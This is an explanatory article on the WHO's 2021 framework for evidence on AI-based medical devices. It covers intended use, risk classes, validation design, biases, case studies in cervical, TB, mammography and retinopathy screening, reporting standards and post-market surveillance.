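# The WHO's 2021 framework on generating evidence for AI-based medical devices

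## What is the framework, who wrote it and for whom?

In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, published *Generating evidence for artificial intelligence-based medical devices*, a framework for training, validating and evaluating such devices. It is about 100 pages long and sets out the evidence that the developer of a medical AI product should have, from the data used to train the model to how the product performs after sale. The WHO wrote it with low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) in mind and used cervical cancer screening as the running example.

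The framework's three main parts follow the life of a product. The first covers development. The second covers validation, which means testing the trained model on data it has not seen, and how to report the results. The third covers deployment and post-market surveillance, the systematic collection and analysis of data on how a device performs once it is on sale. There is also a chapter on procurement for people deciding whether to buy a device. An annex sets out the WHO's minimum standards as eight short lists of what the evidence should cover.

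*Global application of AI-based Medical Devices*, a web page from Harvard Medical School's AI in Medicine programme, describes the framework as aimed at developers and researchers, as well as policy-makers and implementers. An engineer in a start-up and an official in a health ministry need quite different things from such a document, and a good part of it explains each one's work to the other.

### Medical software and its regulators

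The framework covers artificial intelligence-based software as a medical device (AI-SaMD), which is software with a medical purpose that is not part of a hardware device. One example is a phone app that estimates the chance of skin cancer from a photograph of a mole. The program that runs a CT scanner doesn't qualify because it is part of the machine. South Africa's medicines and devices regulator, SAHPRA (2025), makes the same distinction and classifies programs like the scanner's as "software embedded in a medical device".

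The evidence a device needs depends largely on its intended use, which is the manufacturer's statement of what the device does, for which patients, who will use it and in what setting. If two companies sold identical code, one to help specialists in a hospital and the other to replace them in a village clinic, they would need different evidence.

A medical device regulator is the public authority that decides whether a device may be sold. According to HealthManagement (2023), regulators aim to give patients access to safe and effective devices and to keep out those that offer little benefit or pose a risk. Device regulation began about 30 years after national authorities started regulating medicines. AI devices are mostly subject to the same rules as other devices. SAHPRA, for example, holds them to the same principles as conventional devices, including risk management and clinical evaluation.

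Such principles tend not to explain how to meet them. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, for example, requires a clinical evaluation but does not specify how to conduct studies with AI devices, as the scoping review *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* points out. The WHO was trying to fill this kind of gap for countries whose regulators often have far fewer staff than Europe's.

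The framework takes its definitions and risk classes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators agree on common terms and methods but do not jointly approve products. The IMDRF's risk classes for software run from I to IV and depend on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output determines the patient's care. Software that diagnoses a stroke is in class IV, because the condition is critical and the treatment follows from the diagnosis, while software that only adds background information about a mild complaint is in class I. Regulators have taken longer to agree on AI. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from April 2026, still described a harmonised approach as something the forum was working to establish.

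### What the accuracy figures mean

Developers usually report a diagnostic device's performance as its sensitivity, the share of diseased people it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. To calculate either, researchers compare the device's output with a ground truth, which is a reference answer such as a biopsy result.

An invented example shows why sensitivity and specificity are both needed to judge screening software, and why they are still not enough. Suppose 1,000 women come for screening and 20 of them have precancer, abnormal tissue that can turn into cancer. Software with a sensitivity of 90% flags 18 of the 20 and misses two. If its specificity is also 90%, it clears 882 of the 980 women without precancer and flags the other 98. The clinic then has to call back 116 women, only 18 of whom have precancer. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged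 people who have the condition, is about 16%.

In a referral hospital where 200 of every 1,000 women have precancer, the same software flags 180 of those 200 along with 80 healthy women, so its positive predictive value rises to 69%. A developer who tests the software in the hospital and sells it to the screening clinic can therefore quote accurate figures and still leave the clinic with many false alarms it did not expect.

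### The evidence in 2020

Most studies of medical AI at the time were retrospective, meaning that researchers ran the software on old scans or records with known outcomes. Such studies are a cheap, quick and sensible first step, but they can't show what happens when a nurse takes a blurry picture in bad light, or whether anyone acts on the software's results.

A randomised trial comes much closer. Researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without the device, then compare the two groups. The WHO counted only seven randomised trials of AI devices in all of medicine by September 2020, five of them in endoscopy, where a doctor looks inside the body with a small camera. Endoscopy probably has the most because trials there are easy to run. The software can mark suspicious spots on the live video, and the researchers know almost at once how many growths the doctor found. Researchers running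 a cancer screening trial might have to wait years for the outcome that matters.

The studies that did exist also had problems. Sameer Pujari, then acting head of a unit in the WHO's digital health department, listed several in his 2021 slides, *Global strategy on Digital Health & AI for health*. Developers often evaluated their own products in-house, using different metrics and test data, so outsiders could not compare the results. He noted that training data had to reflect differences between regions, sexes, age groups, hospitals and hospital equipment. The bottleneck was annotated data, meaning images or records that an expert has labelled.

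These complaints largely still apply. The European scoping review found that developers still validate AI devices predominantly on data that resemble the training data, so a model may do well in testing and fail in the real world. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent count. It is not directly comparable with the WHO's seven, which counts trials rather than devices, and a randomised trial can measure something short of a patient outcome, such as the number of growths a doctor spots. Still, neither figure suggests that the shortage is over.

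### Who wrote it

Stephanie Kuku drafted the framework in the WHO's digital health department. Unitaid, a global health agency that pays to bring new health products to poorer countries, funded the work. According to *Stephanie Kuku*, a profile by the British health think tank the King's Fund, she is a senior adviser and consultant to the WHO department and holds a doctorate in clinical research in oncology from University College London. She also sat on the council of the British Gynaecological Cancer Society during her clinical career, according to the same profile.

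Outside experts then reviewed the draft, including people from Google Health and Harvard. Industry review is normal for a document of this kind, and engineers who have built such products know where they fail. But some of the comments came from a company with a stake in how demanding the requirements would be.

It is safest to describe the framework as a WHO document that Kuku drafted and Harvard researchers reviewed. Harvard's AI in Medicine programme seems to claim a larger role, writing on its web page that "together with the World Health Organization we defined a first-of-its-kind framework". In the framework, the WHO lists the programme's Hugo Aerts and Danielle Bitterman as reviewers. Both descriptions could be true, since a reviewer can change a text a great deal, but the WHO's list is more specific and more likely to be accurate about credit.

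### The link to the ITU/WHO focus group

People often connect the framework with FG-AI4H, the focus group on AI for health. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, founded the group with the WHO. WHO's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* describes it as an open group of experts who were to develop a general framework for benchmarking health AI, which means scoring different systems in a comparable way. The group ran from July 2018 to September 2023, according to the ITU, and anyone could join for free.

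The framework is less closely tied to FG-AI4H than their shared parent organisation, subject and period might suggest. In the framework, the WHO names FG-AI4H as one of several bodies developing a way to evaluate medical AI, and lists one of the group's drafts, FG-AI4H-I-036, among its sources. That draft became the group's guide to good practices for health applications of machine learning, written for manufacturers and regulators.

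There was also some overlap in people. Pujari gave input to the framework and was vice chair of the focus group. But he treats the two separately in his 2021 slides, where he describes the evidence framework as something the WHO is working on, in a passage about cancer screening, and only later turns to the focus group and its structure.

Meanwhile, the focus group was writing its own guide. ITU's *Report of the 12th meeting (Meeting L) of the Focus Group* (2021), from May of that year, records that 111 participants reviewed 24 documents in progress, including one on the clinical evaluation of AI for health by a separate team with three co-chairs. The contents page of the ITU's draft from that month lists many of the same topics as the WHO's framework, including testing and validation, clinical studies, deployment and ongoing monitoring. It also lists a chapter on economic evaluation. The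 group published the finished version in 2023.

ITU's *Documents* (2022), the paper list for the group's September 2022 meeting in Helsinki, includes a slide presentation with nearly the same title as the framework, which had already been published. The list gives the WHO as the presentation's source, whereas the group's own reports appear under the names of their editors or of the group. So the WHO presented its framework to the focus group much as an outside body would. None of these papers shows that the framework was a product of FG-AI4H, and it seems better to treat the two as related but separate projects that shared an adviser and a reading list.

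### Standing and exclusions

The framework is neither binding nor a standardised guideline. A developer who ignores it breaks no rule, unless a national regulator or a buyer writes its contents into their own requirements. Its influence comes from the WHO's reputation, which probably matters most in countries that have not yet written their own rules.

The WHO also left out two large subjects. One is technical software verification, which checks that a program does what its specification demands. A program can pass every such check and still be useless to patients, because the specification was wrong or the model learned from the wrong data. The framework focuses on clinical evidence, which addresses whether the program is useful to patients.

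The framework also excludes adaptive algorithms, which change with use, for instance by learning from each new patient. It covers only locked algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. This exclusion makes practical sense because no fixed set of studies can establish how a changing device will perform. If a hospital tests an adaptive device in March, the device may behave differently by September, and the March results might no longer describe it.

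The WHO's staff knew that the exclusion had a drawback, though. In the same 2021 slides, Pujari describes AI development as a cycle of new data, retraining and retesting, in contrast to the usual assumption that developers train a system once and then use it. The framework still covers part of that cycle, because a manufacturer can retrain a model, lock it again and release it as a new version. But with each new version, it is unclear how much of the old evidence still applies.

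### Why cervical cancer

The WHO's main argument for using cervical cancer as its example is that the disease killed 311,000 women in 2018, over 85% of them in low- and middle-income countries. The gap between rich and poor countries is so wide largely because the disease is preventable where women are screened. Precancer takes years to turn into cancer, and a clinic that finds it in time can usually treat it with a short procedure.

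The WHO also had a deadline, because its strategy for eliminating cervical cancer sets three targets for 2030. Pujari quotes the target that 70% of women should have had a high-performance test by the age of 35 and again by 45. Countries short of laboratories and specialists will struggle to meet it. Many of them rely on nurses who wipe the cervix with dilute vinegar and look for patches that turn white, and nurses' judgements differ a good deal. Software that assesses photographs of the cervix might be more accurate, or at least more consistent. Pujari's slides describe a consortium that was building such software under the name Automated Visual Evaluation, in collaboration with the WHO.

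Besides cervical screening, the slides feature a pilot in Senegal, where the WHO and the ITU planned to deploy three algorithms in six clinics to detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage that can lead to blindness. But the framework may have begun with the cervical work. Pujari describes it as a framework for evidence generation and essential requirements for AI "in Cervical Cancer Screening", with no mention of other devices. One line on a slide is weak evidence, and he may have been describing only the part that suited his talk. If the general document did grow out of a cervical screening project, that would explain why its example is a device that uses an image to separate healthy people from those who need further examination. Lessons from such a device apply quite easily to software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, but less easily to software that monitors a hospital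 patient's records and warns of sepsis, because there is no single image to label and the right answer can change by the hour.

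## What must a developer show before a device reaches patients?

Under the WHO's framework, a company that wants to sell cervical screening software begins by stating the software's intended use. "Software that examines photographs of the cervix" would be too vague, because it leaves out who takes the photograph and what happens to the woman afterwards. A fuller statement might be that nurses at primary care clinics apply vinegar to the cervix in women aged 30 to 49 and photograph it with a phone, and that the software assesses the photograph and advises the nurse whether to treat.

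Nearly every part of that statement requires the company to provide some evidence. If nurses will take the photographs, a study in which gynaecologists took them doesn't show whether nurses' photographs are good enough. If the clinics see many women with HIV, which raises the risk of cervical cancer, the test data need to include enough of them to give a separate result for that group. The company can honestly narrow the statement to fit the data it has, but it will then have fewer buyers.

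### How the intended use sets the risk class

The intended use also determines the device's risk class on the IMDRF's grid.

| Condition | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives management | Software informs management |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The WHO grades precancer as "serious", so the middle row applies. The software is in class III if it diagnoses precancer and the nurse treats based on its answer. It is in class II if it selects women for a closer examination, because it then drives their management. It is in class I if it only gives the nurse extra information to consider.

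All three products could run the same code, so a company has an incentive to write "informs" on the label to face lighter requirements. A regulator should ask what nurses will do with the result. In a busy clinic with no specialist, they may treat every woman the software flags, whatever the label says.

The "serious" grade is also debatable. The disease develops slowly, so if one test misses it, the next normally offers another chance to catch it. But under the WHO's target of two tests, a woman whom the software wrongly clears at 35 might not return for ten years, and by then she could have cancer. Where women are screened so rarely, a cautious regulator could reasonably treat the condition as critical, which would put the version that diagnoses in class IV.

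### Four phases of evidence

The WHO divides the evidence into four phases, rather like the phases of drug trials: feasibility, capability, effectiveness and durability.

A feasibility study of the cervical software might use 300 clear photographs from one hospital. If the software can tell precancer from healthy tissue in them, the idea deserves more money, but the result is very weak evidence of how well a finished product would work. To show capability, the developer tests the finished model under controlled conditions on images it has never processed. Good results show that the software can do the task when the images are suitable.

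Retrospective studies can establish feasibility and capability, but not effectiveness, however many images they include. To show effectiveness, the company needs nurses to use the software with real patients in ordinary clinics. To show durability, meaning that performance holds up over time, it needs to monitor the software after sale.

### Dividing the images

The minimum standards have separate lists for model development and data management, and many of the problems in both involve how developers divide their data. The WHO gives the example of a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, whose developers used 102,540 images for training, 25,635 for tuning and 11,711 for testing.

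During training, the model's internal numbers are adjusted until its answers match the labels. The developers then run several versions of the model on the tuning images and choose between them. They might also use these images to decide how suspicious a picture has to look before the software flags it. In the retinopathy example, the tuning images were exactly a fifth of the development images. The developers set the test images aside until they have made all these choices. If they looked at the test results earlier, they would probably make choices that happened to suit those images.

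A developer must put all of one patient's images in the same set, either training or test. Suppose a nurse takes four photographs of each woman's cervix, and the developer assigns the photographs to the sets at random. Many women will then have photographs in both. The model can learn to recognise a particular woman's cervix, from its shape or an old scar, and reproduce the label that went with it in training. This raises the test score but doesn't help with new patients. To prevent it, the developer has to divide the women between the sets and keep each woman's photographs together. That requires a record of which photographs belong to which woman, which anonymised collections may lack.

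Splitting the data by patient doesn't remove every misleading clue. If most of the women with precancer were photographed in a referral hospital and most of the healthy women in village clinics, the model may learn to tell the two cameras apart. The test set would contain the same pattern, so nobody would notice the mistake until they tried the software at another site.

Engineers often call the tuning images the "validation set", but to a clinician validation means testing the finished product. An engineer could truthfully write that the retinopathy model had a validation set of 25,635 images, and a health official could mistakenly think the company had tested the product on all of them. The official should ask whether the developers made any choices based on those images, because if they did, the images were for tuning.

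### What counts as the right answer

The WHO ranks ground truth above expert labels. For the cervical device, ground truth would be the result of a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a small piece of tissue under a microscope. An expert label would be a gynaecologist's opinion of the photograph. A model trained on such opinions can match them very closely, but it will also learn the gynaecologists' mistakes, and a test against the same kind of label won't reveal them. Biopsies are not perfect either, since the doctor may take tissue from the wrong spot and pathologists sometimes disagree, but they show the disease much more directly than a photograph does.

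Developers use expert labels because they are much cheaper than biopsies. A company can pay gynaecologists to label thousands of old photographs in a few weeks. Biopsies require patients' consent as well as clinics and pathologists, which are scarcest in the countries the WHO had in mind.

The framework warns about several biases. Spectrum bias arises when the cases in a study are easier, or otherwise different in severity, from those in practice. If a developer tests the software only on advanced precancer and healthy cervixes, the study leaves out the inflamed or ambiguous ones that are hard to classify. Selection bias arises when the people in the data differ from those who will use the service. Women who attend a city hospital may be richer, older or more worried about symptoms than women who come to a rural screening day.

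Biopsies cause a further problem, because doctors usually take them only from lesions that look suspicious. Suppose that 20 women out of 1,000 have precancer, and that doctors biopsy the 100 women who have suspicious lesions and find 14 of the cases. The other six women with precancer have no biopsy and enter the data as healthy. If the software flags 13 of the 14 known cases and none of the six missed ones, the developer will calculate a sensitivity of 93%, but the true figure is 13 out of 20, or 65%. If the software did flag the six missed cases, the developer would count them as false alarms.

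Taking biopsies from every woman would solve this, but few ethics committees would approve it for hundreds of women who look healthy. Researchers can instead wait and see who becomes ill. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a study of a Swiss screening programme, linked screening records from 2022 and 2023 to the regional cancer registry to identify cancers diagnosed within a year of a mammogram. Many poorer countries have no registry that could support this, and with precancer the wait would be far longer than a year.

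### Testing the device somewhere else

Internal validation tests a model on unseen data from the same source as its training data, so it can't show whether the model depends on something peculiar to that source. The WHO therefore also wants external validation, on independent data from another place, population, time or imaging device. Both of its examples of external validation compare several commercial products on the same patients.

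Researchers in Stockholm ran three mammography systems on images from 8,805 women, 739 of whom had breast cancer. To make the comparison fair, they set each system to clear the same share of healthy women as the radiologists who had first read the images. The best system then caught 81.9% of the cancers, the radiologists caught 77.4%, and the other two systems caught about 67%. The researchers judged only the best system good enough to test in clinical trials as an independent reader of mammograms.

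Without this comparison, a buyer would have had little chance of telling the three products apart. But the study doesn't show how many of the women flagged in a real screening programme would have cancer, because the researchers deliberately included far more cancer cases than a programme would find. It was also retrospective, so no radiologist had to decide what to do when the software's result differed from their own.

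The other example comes from Dhaka, Bangladesh, where researchers tested five systems that check chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis (TB). The design was unusually strong. The researchers recruited people aged 15 and over as they arrived at three screening centres, and used data that none of the companies had used to train its product. Everyone had both an X-ray and a laboratory test for TB, whether or not the X-ray looked suspicious, so the study avoided the problem with selective biopsies.

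The WHO reports 23,566 participants, but the final manuscript, *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)* (2020), gives 23,954. The manuscript went through three versions between June 2020 and May 2021, so the WHO may have used an earlier one. The difference is under 2% and doesn't affect the argument. The framework also doesn't mention that one of the five products was Dutch.

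All five systems did better than the Bangladeshi radiologists who read the same X-rays. Stop TB Partnership's *The results are in* (2021), the announcement from the organisation behind the study, led with that result and said the systems outperformed humans "by far". But in the same study, only two of the five met the WHO's target of at least 90% sensitivity and at least 70% specificity for a test that decides who should go on to a laboratory test for TB. With sensitivity set at 90%, the Indian product qXR had a specificity of 74.3% and the Dutch product CAD4TB had 72.9%. All five did worse in older people and in people who had had TB before, probably because old scars in the lungs can resemble active disease.

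So beating the local radiologists was a much easier standard than the WHO's target. The weaker results in some groups also matter because a clinic with many elderly patients could get noticeably worse results than the headline figures suggest. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (2026) takes the same approach further, comparing seven TB algorithms on X-rays from adults with at least two weeks of cough in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. It reports accuracy by country and for key groups as well as overall.

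An "externally validated" device may also have undergone far more modest testing. *Artificial intelligence in mammography*, a systematic review, covers 30 external validation studies, some with samples of only 200. In 18 of them, researchers tested the algorithm as an independent reader, without a radiologist. This design suits a product meant to replace a reader, but it does not test whether radiologists do better with the product's help. Five of the studies tested the algorithm both alone and as an assistant. In one of them, radiologists improved slightly with the software's help, while the software alone was about as good as they were.

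For the cervical device, a convincing external validation would probably need photographs from several countries, taken by nurses with the phones they will use in practice. The choice of phone could matter, since performance in the Swiss mammography study varied considerably with the machine that took the images. Phones differ in their lenses and flashes, and many alter a picture automatically before anyone looks at it.

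### What happens after a failed test

Under the external validation standards, a developer whose device misses its performance target should retrain the model and test it again on new data. Collecting another test set is slow and expensive, but a second result from the old one would be hard to trust.

One reason is that the developers have now seen where the model failed. If it missed precancer in several photographs with heavy glare, they may sensibly add glare to the training images. But this will correct only the failures found in that test set, and the model's other weaknesses will remain.

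A model can also pass a test by luck. Suppose the target is to find 90 out of 100 women with precancer, and the model's true sensitivity is only 85%. It still has about a 10% chance of reaching 90, depending on which women are in the test set. If the company makes five versions, all with a true sensitivity of 85%, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The chance would be lower if all five were tested on the same women, because the versions would tend to miss the same ones. The company would announce only the version that passed, and outsiders would have no way of knowing about the others.

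The rule is sound but expensive to follow. If 2% of women have precancer, a developer has to screen about 5,000 to find 100 cases, then about 5,000 more for the retest. A small company working in poorer countries may not be able to afford that. A health ministry or university could help by keeping a large collection of images hidden from developers and releasing a fresh portion for each test. Somebody would have to pay for this, but several companies could share the cost.

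### Reporting the results

A regulator can make little use of a sound study if the report omits the methods. The WHO points developers to SPIRIT-AI, a checklist for the protocol written before a trial, and CONSORT-AI, a checklist for the report written afterwards. Both appeared in 2020 and extend older checklists for clinical trials. They cover details that don't arise in drug trials, such as the version of the algorithm used, the skills its users needed and how the team handled poor-quality images.

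The question about poor images matters a great deal for cervical screening. Suppose nurses photograph 1,000 women and 150 of the pictures are too blurred to use. The developer can leave these out and report a sensitivity of 90% among the rest, but a clinic would have to photograph those 150 women again, examine them some other way or send them home without a result. If the report doesn't mention the exclusions, the clinic will discover the problem only when it screens its own patients.

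The framework also includes the "Model Facts" label, a one-page summary for clinicians, similar to the leaflet in a box of medicine. It covers what the model does, how well it performed and in whom, and when not to use it. Few nurses will read a trial report, so this page may do more for safety than either checklist if the company keeps it up to date. Regulators have since taken up the idea of standard labels. IMDRF's 2026 draft has a chapter on transparency and labelling, with an appendix of labelling elements.

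In 2021 the WHO listed three further guidelines as in development, and all have since appeared. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early studies in which clinicians start to use a system with patients. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, so it most closely matches the cervical device's external validation. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* (Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues, 2026) includes all three among the standards that credible clinical evaluation needs. Anyone using the framework today should use the updated list instead of the original.

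Researchers do not always follow the checklists available to them. The Swiss mammography team followed STARD, the older, general guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies, perhaps because they planned the work before the AI version came out. Babu and colleagues first said their review complied with PRISMA, the reporting rules for systematic reviews, but later withdrew that statement.

Newer kinds of software make reporting even harder. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 studies of models that process images and text together, some of which can draft a radiologist's report. Human experts had assessed the output in only four of the studies, and none gave the software's running speed. The sample is small and its models date from 2020 to 2024, so it can't be taken to represent the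 whole field. Still, sensitivity and specificity suit software that answers yes or no, and a drafted report can be wrong in many other ways, such as describing a fracture that isn't there. The paper proposes its own minimum standard for validating and reporting such models.

### The missing pass mark

The WHO sets no numerical pass mark, so a developer can meet all these standards and still not know whether the device is good enough. This is probably the most serious objection to the minimum standards. A company can choose a low target and meet it, and a small regulator may lack the expertise to object.

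The WHO's reason is that acceptable accuracy varies between clinical areas and clinicians' own performance varies widely. Both points are true. A missed stroke does far more harm than a missed mild rash, so no single accuracy figure could suit every device in the risk grid. The Stockholm results show why comparing software to clinicians is difficult. A system that catches 67% of cancers is a poor substitute for radiologists who catch 77%, but it might be worth having where there is no radiologist.

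This is a good argument against one pass mark for all of medicine, but a weaker one against pass marks for particular diseases, such as the one the WHO already has for TB. In Dhaka, all five products beat the radiologists but three missed the WHO's target, so the target distinguished between the products and the comparison with radiologists did not. The WHO could have included a similar figure for cervical screening, its example throughout the framework, if only as an illustration.

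Even a clear numerical threshold can be open to dispute, as later TB studies show. *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control*, a scoping review, describes a test of earlier versions of qXR and CAD4TB on 2,370 adults with symptoms in Karachi. According to the review, both met the WHO's criteria, although CAD4TB's specificity was 69%, just under the required 70%. The review also covers a study of 1,392 adults in Lesotho and South Africa, nearly half of whom had HIV. Version 7 of CAD4TB, which had met the criteria in Dhaka, had a specificity of 68.2% in this study at 90% sensitivity.

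The margin of error in both studies extends above 70%, so neither is a clear failure. But a regulator who had read only the Dhaka paper would have passed the product, while one who had read only the southern African study might have refused it. A pass mark is most useful when it comes with rules about whom to test and how to treat a borderline result. For diseases with no WHO target, the best substitute is probably a target that the developer publishes, with reasons, before the test begins. The regulator would still have to decide whether, say, 85% sensitivity is enough for women who may be screened only twice in their lives, but the developer could not lower the target after seeing the results.

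## What must be shown in the clinic and after sale?

A device can do well in external validation and still work badly in a clinic. The WHO's example is a Google system that screens for diabetic retinopathy using photographs of the eye. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses in 11 Thai clinics used it.

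Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 MIT Technology Review article. Nurses photographed patients' eyes at check-ups and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, whose answer could take 10 weeks. Google's system was over 90% accurate and could in principle produce a result within 10 minutes.

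In the clinics, 21% of the images were too poor for the system to grade. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and Google had designed the system to reject any image below a certain quality. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses tried to retake or edit the pictures instead, which took time and didn't always work. The system also had to upload each image over the internet, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that she could screen only 10 of them in the first two hours.

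An accuracy test would not have revealed these problems. A strict quality threshold has almost no effect when the test images are sharp, but in a Thai clinic it could make a patient miss a day's work. Nurses were especially frustrated when they believed that a rejected image showed a healthy eye.

*AI in the "Real World"* (2020), a critique of the project, argues that Google should have studied the clinics' routines before deployment. This criticism is a little harsh, because the research was a check before wider use, and Google's own staff published the unflattering results. But the main point seems right, because Google could have given nurses a camera and counted the blurred pictures before it finished the model.

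The system remained accurate in the clinic. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) tested it on 7,651 patients at nine sites in Thailand's national screening programme. It caught 91.4% of cases of vision-threatening retinopathy, while the regional specialists who checked every image caught 84.8%. Both had a specificity of about 95%. Despite its higher sensitivity, the system could still make nurses' work harder.

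The nine sites referred 31.5% of these patients to a specialist because of eye disease, poor eyesight or an ungradable image. Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes, or 2.7 million people, each year. At that rate, screening would produce about 850,000 referrals a year, more than 4,000 for each retinal specialist. The actual number per specialist would probably be lower, since general eye doctors can see some of these patients and repeat screening should find fewer new cases. Even so, a ministry that bought the software to reduce its specialists' workload could end up sending them more patients.

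Google kept developing the system and had screened over 200,000 patients in several countries by the time it published *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*. One of the company's lessons was that the quality of training data matters more than the quantity.

A usability study of the cervical software under the WHO's standards would take place in ordinary clinics, with the nurses who will use the product. The researchers would count the unusable photographs, time each examination and watch what nurses do when the phone has no signal. They could also run the software in "silent mode", a method included in the IMDRF's 2026 draft. In this mode, the software processes real patients' images but nobody in the clinic sees its answers, so its mistakes can't affect care.

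### Measuring the effect on patients

The WHO's standards for clinical impact cover comparison with the gold standard, patient outcomes, harms and user experience. For precancer, the gold standard, or best accepted test, is a biopsy. Comparing the software with biopsies shows how often it is wrong, but not whether women are better off with it, which depends on what they would have had otherwise. If nurses currently rely on the vinegar test, a trial should compare the software with that.

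A health ministry could give the software to 20 clinics chosen at random from 40, then count the women with precancer in each group who received treatment within six months. Counting treatments is better than counting correct results, because a correct result doesn't help a woman who never returns for treatment. The researchers would also have to count the healthy women who were treated. If nurses treat on the spot, most treatments will be unnecessary because screening produces so many false alarms.

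By this standard the Thai evidence is incomplete, because Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues did not measure whether fewer people lost their sight. They measured whether the software recognised retinopathy in real time with real patients, which is much better than a test on old images.

### Discrimination, calibration and prevalence

Much diagnostic software produces a probability, which someone then turns into a yes or no. The WHO separates two qualities of this probability. The first is discrimination, which is how well the software gives higher scores to people with the disease than to people without it. Researchers often report it as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

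Calibration concerns whether the probabilities are correct. Among women to whom the software gives a 30% chance of precancer, about 30% should have it. A model can discriminate well but still be badly calibrated. If every score were twice as high as it should be, the women's order and the AUC would stay the same, but a nurse told to treat anyone above 20% would treat some women whose real risk was just over 10%.

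Calibration often fails when a device moves to a place where the disease is rarer. The same problem affects the positive predictive value, which follows from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence (the share of people who have the disease):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table applies the formula to a device with a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.91, used on 10,000 people. Both prevalences are illustrative.

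| | 30% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with the disease | 3,000 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 2,610 | 174 |
| Wrongly flagged | 630 | 882 |
| Flagged people who have the disease (PPV) | about 81% | about 16% |
| Cleared people who are healthy | about 94% | about 99.7% |

The probabilities need a similar correction. If a model is well calibrated at 30% prevalence and gives a woman a 50% chance of precancer, the probability for the same photograph at 2% prevalence should be about 4.5%.

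Developers often test on samples with extra cases, as the Stockholm researchers did, because it is the cheapest way to measure sensitivity. This is fine as long as they recalculate the predictive values for the population that will use the device. A buyer can easily do the calculation if the report gives sensitivity and specificity. The calculation assumes that both stay the same in the new setting, which may be wrong if the original test had spectrum bias.

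### A fair comparison with clinicians

Developers often report that their software beats doctors, but a study can easily be designed to produce that result. In a clinic, a gynaecologist can ask about bleeding, move the light and look again. A study that gives her one photograph and ten seconds tests her on a task she never does. A fair study would give clinicians the information they normally have, recruit clinicians with typical experience, and use cases that neither they nor the model have seen. It also has to compare the software and the clinicians at equal sensitivity or equal specificity, because software can always catch more disease by flagging more people.

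The Thai comparison does fairly well on these points. The specialists and the software assessed the same patients, and their specificities were almost identical, so the software's higher sensitivity did not come from raising more false alarms. However, the reference answer came from a panel of other retina specialists rather than an independent test. MIT Technology Review quotes Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor who runs a company with a rival product, questioning how useful such comparisons are when human doctors disagree all the time.

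If nurses will keep making the decisions, it is more useful to compare nurses with the software to nurses without it. The IMDRF draft recommends that manufacturers consider studies of this "human-AI team". People may accept wrong answers because a machine produced them, or ignore right ones after too many false alarms. The draft adds that these habits can develop over time and go unnoticed in early testing, and that clinicians may gradually lose skills they no longer practise. A six-week trial would probably be too short to detect these problems.

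### Watching the device after sale

A company uses post-market surveillance to find out how well its device works after sale. Surveillance starts before the first sale, when the company decides what to measure and what result would be bad enough to act on. The IMDRF draft recommends separate figures for important groups of patients and for each site, because a device can do well on average and still fail at one clinic.

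Some information, such as complaints and reports of harm, takes little effort to collect. The software can also log each image, the answer it gave, the model version and whether the nurse followed the advice. Interviews and surveys can help explain patterns in the log. If nurses overrule the software half the time, for example, its answers may be wrong or may arrive after the woman has left.

The log does not show who had precancer. Clinics don't biopsy women the software clears, so the company can't calculate sensitivity from routine use and has to rely on indirect signs. If a clinic normally flags 11% of women and then flags 20% for two months, something has changed, though it may only be the phone. A single clinic also sees too few cases to reveal a modest drop in sensitivity. One that screens 1,000 women a year at 2% prevalence sees about 20 with precancer. If sensitivity fell from 90%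 to 80%, it would miss four instead of two, and nobody could distinguish that from chance. To detect such a drop, the company would have to combine data from many clinics.

Drift is a fall in performance without any change to the model. It happens when new patients, equipment or habits no longer match the training data. Vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus behind nearly all cervical cancer, could cause something similar in cervical screening, because precancer will become rarer as vaccinated girls reach screening age. If prevalence fell from 2% to 1%, the device in the table would be right for about one in eleven of the women it flags, down from one in six, with the same sensitivity and specificity.

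Under the WHO's framework, the manufacturer may then have to review the balance of benefit and risk again, retrain the model or recall the product, depending on the problem. Falling prevalence might lead to a benefit-risk review, because the software still works as before but a larger share of the women it flags are healthy. If a popular new phone produces images that the model misreads, it makes sense to retrain the model and validate it again. A recall would be reasonable if the software were reporting women with obvious disease as healthy and the company couldn't quickly explain why. The manufacturer could also go back to an earlier version of the software, an easier option that the IMDRF draft mentions.

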